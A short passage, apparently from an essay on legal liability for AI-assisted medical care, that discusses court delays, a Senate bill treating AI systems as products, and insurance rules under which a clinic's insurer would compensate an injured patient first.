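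These rulings could take many years, since most cases settle and many contracts require arbitration. Legislators could act sooner. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. A narrower law for supervised digital care could require developers and clinics to carry insurance, publish its coverage limits and keep the records needed to investigate a failure. It could also bar them from capping a patient's damages.

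None of these measures would get the man paid quickly if the defendants disagreed about their shares. A legislature could require the clinic's insurer to pay him first and then recover the developer's share, so that he wouldn't have to wait while the clinic and the developer argued about the threshold. The clinic's insurer would pay first because the clinic dealt with him and chose the programme. Insurance would cost more, and small clinics would need a guaranteed right to recover the money from developers, regardless of their contracts.
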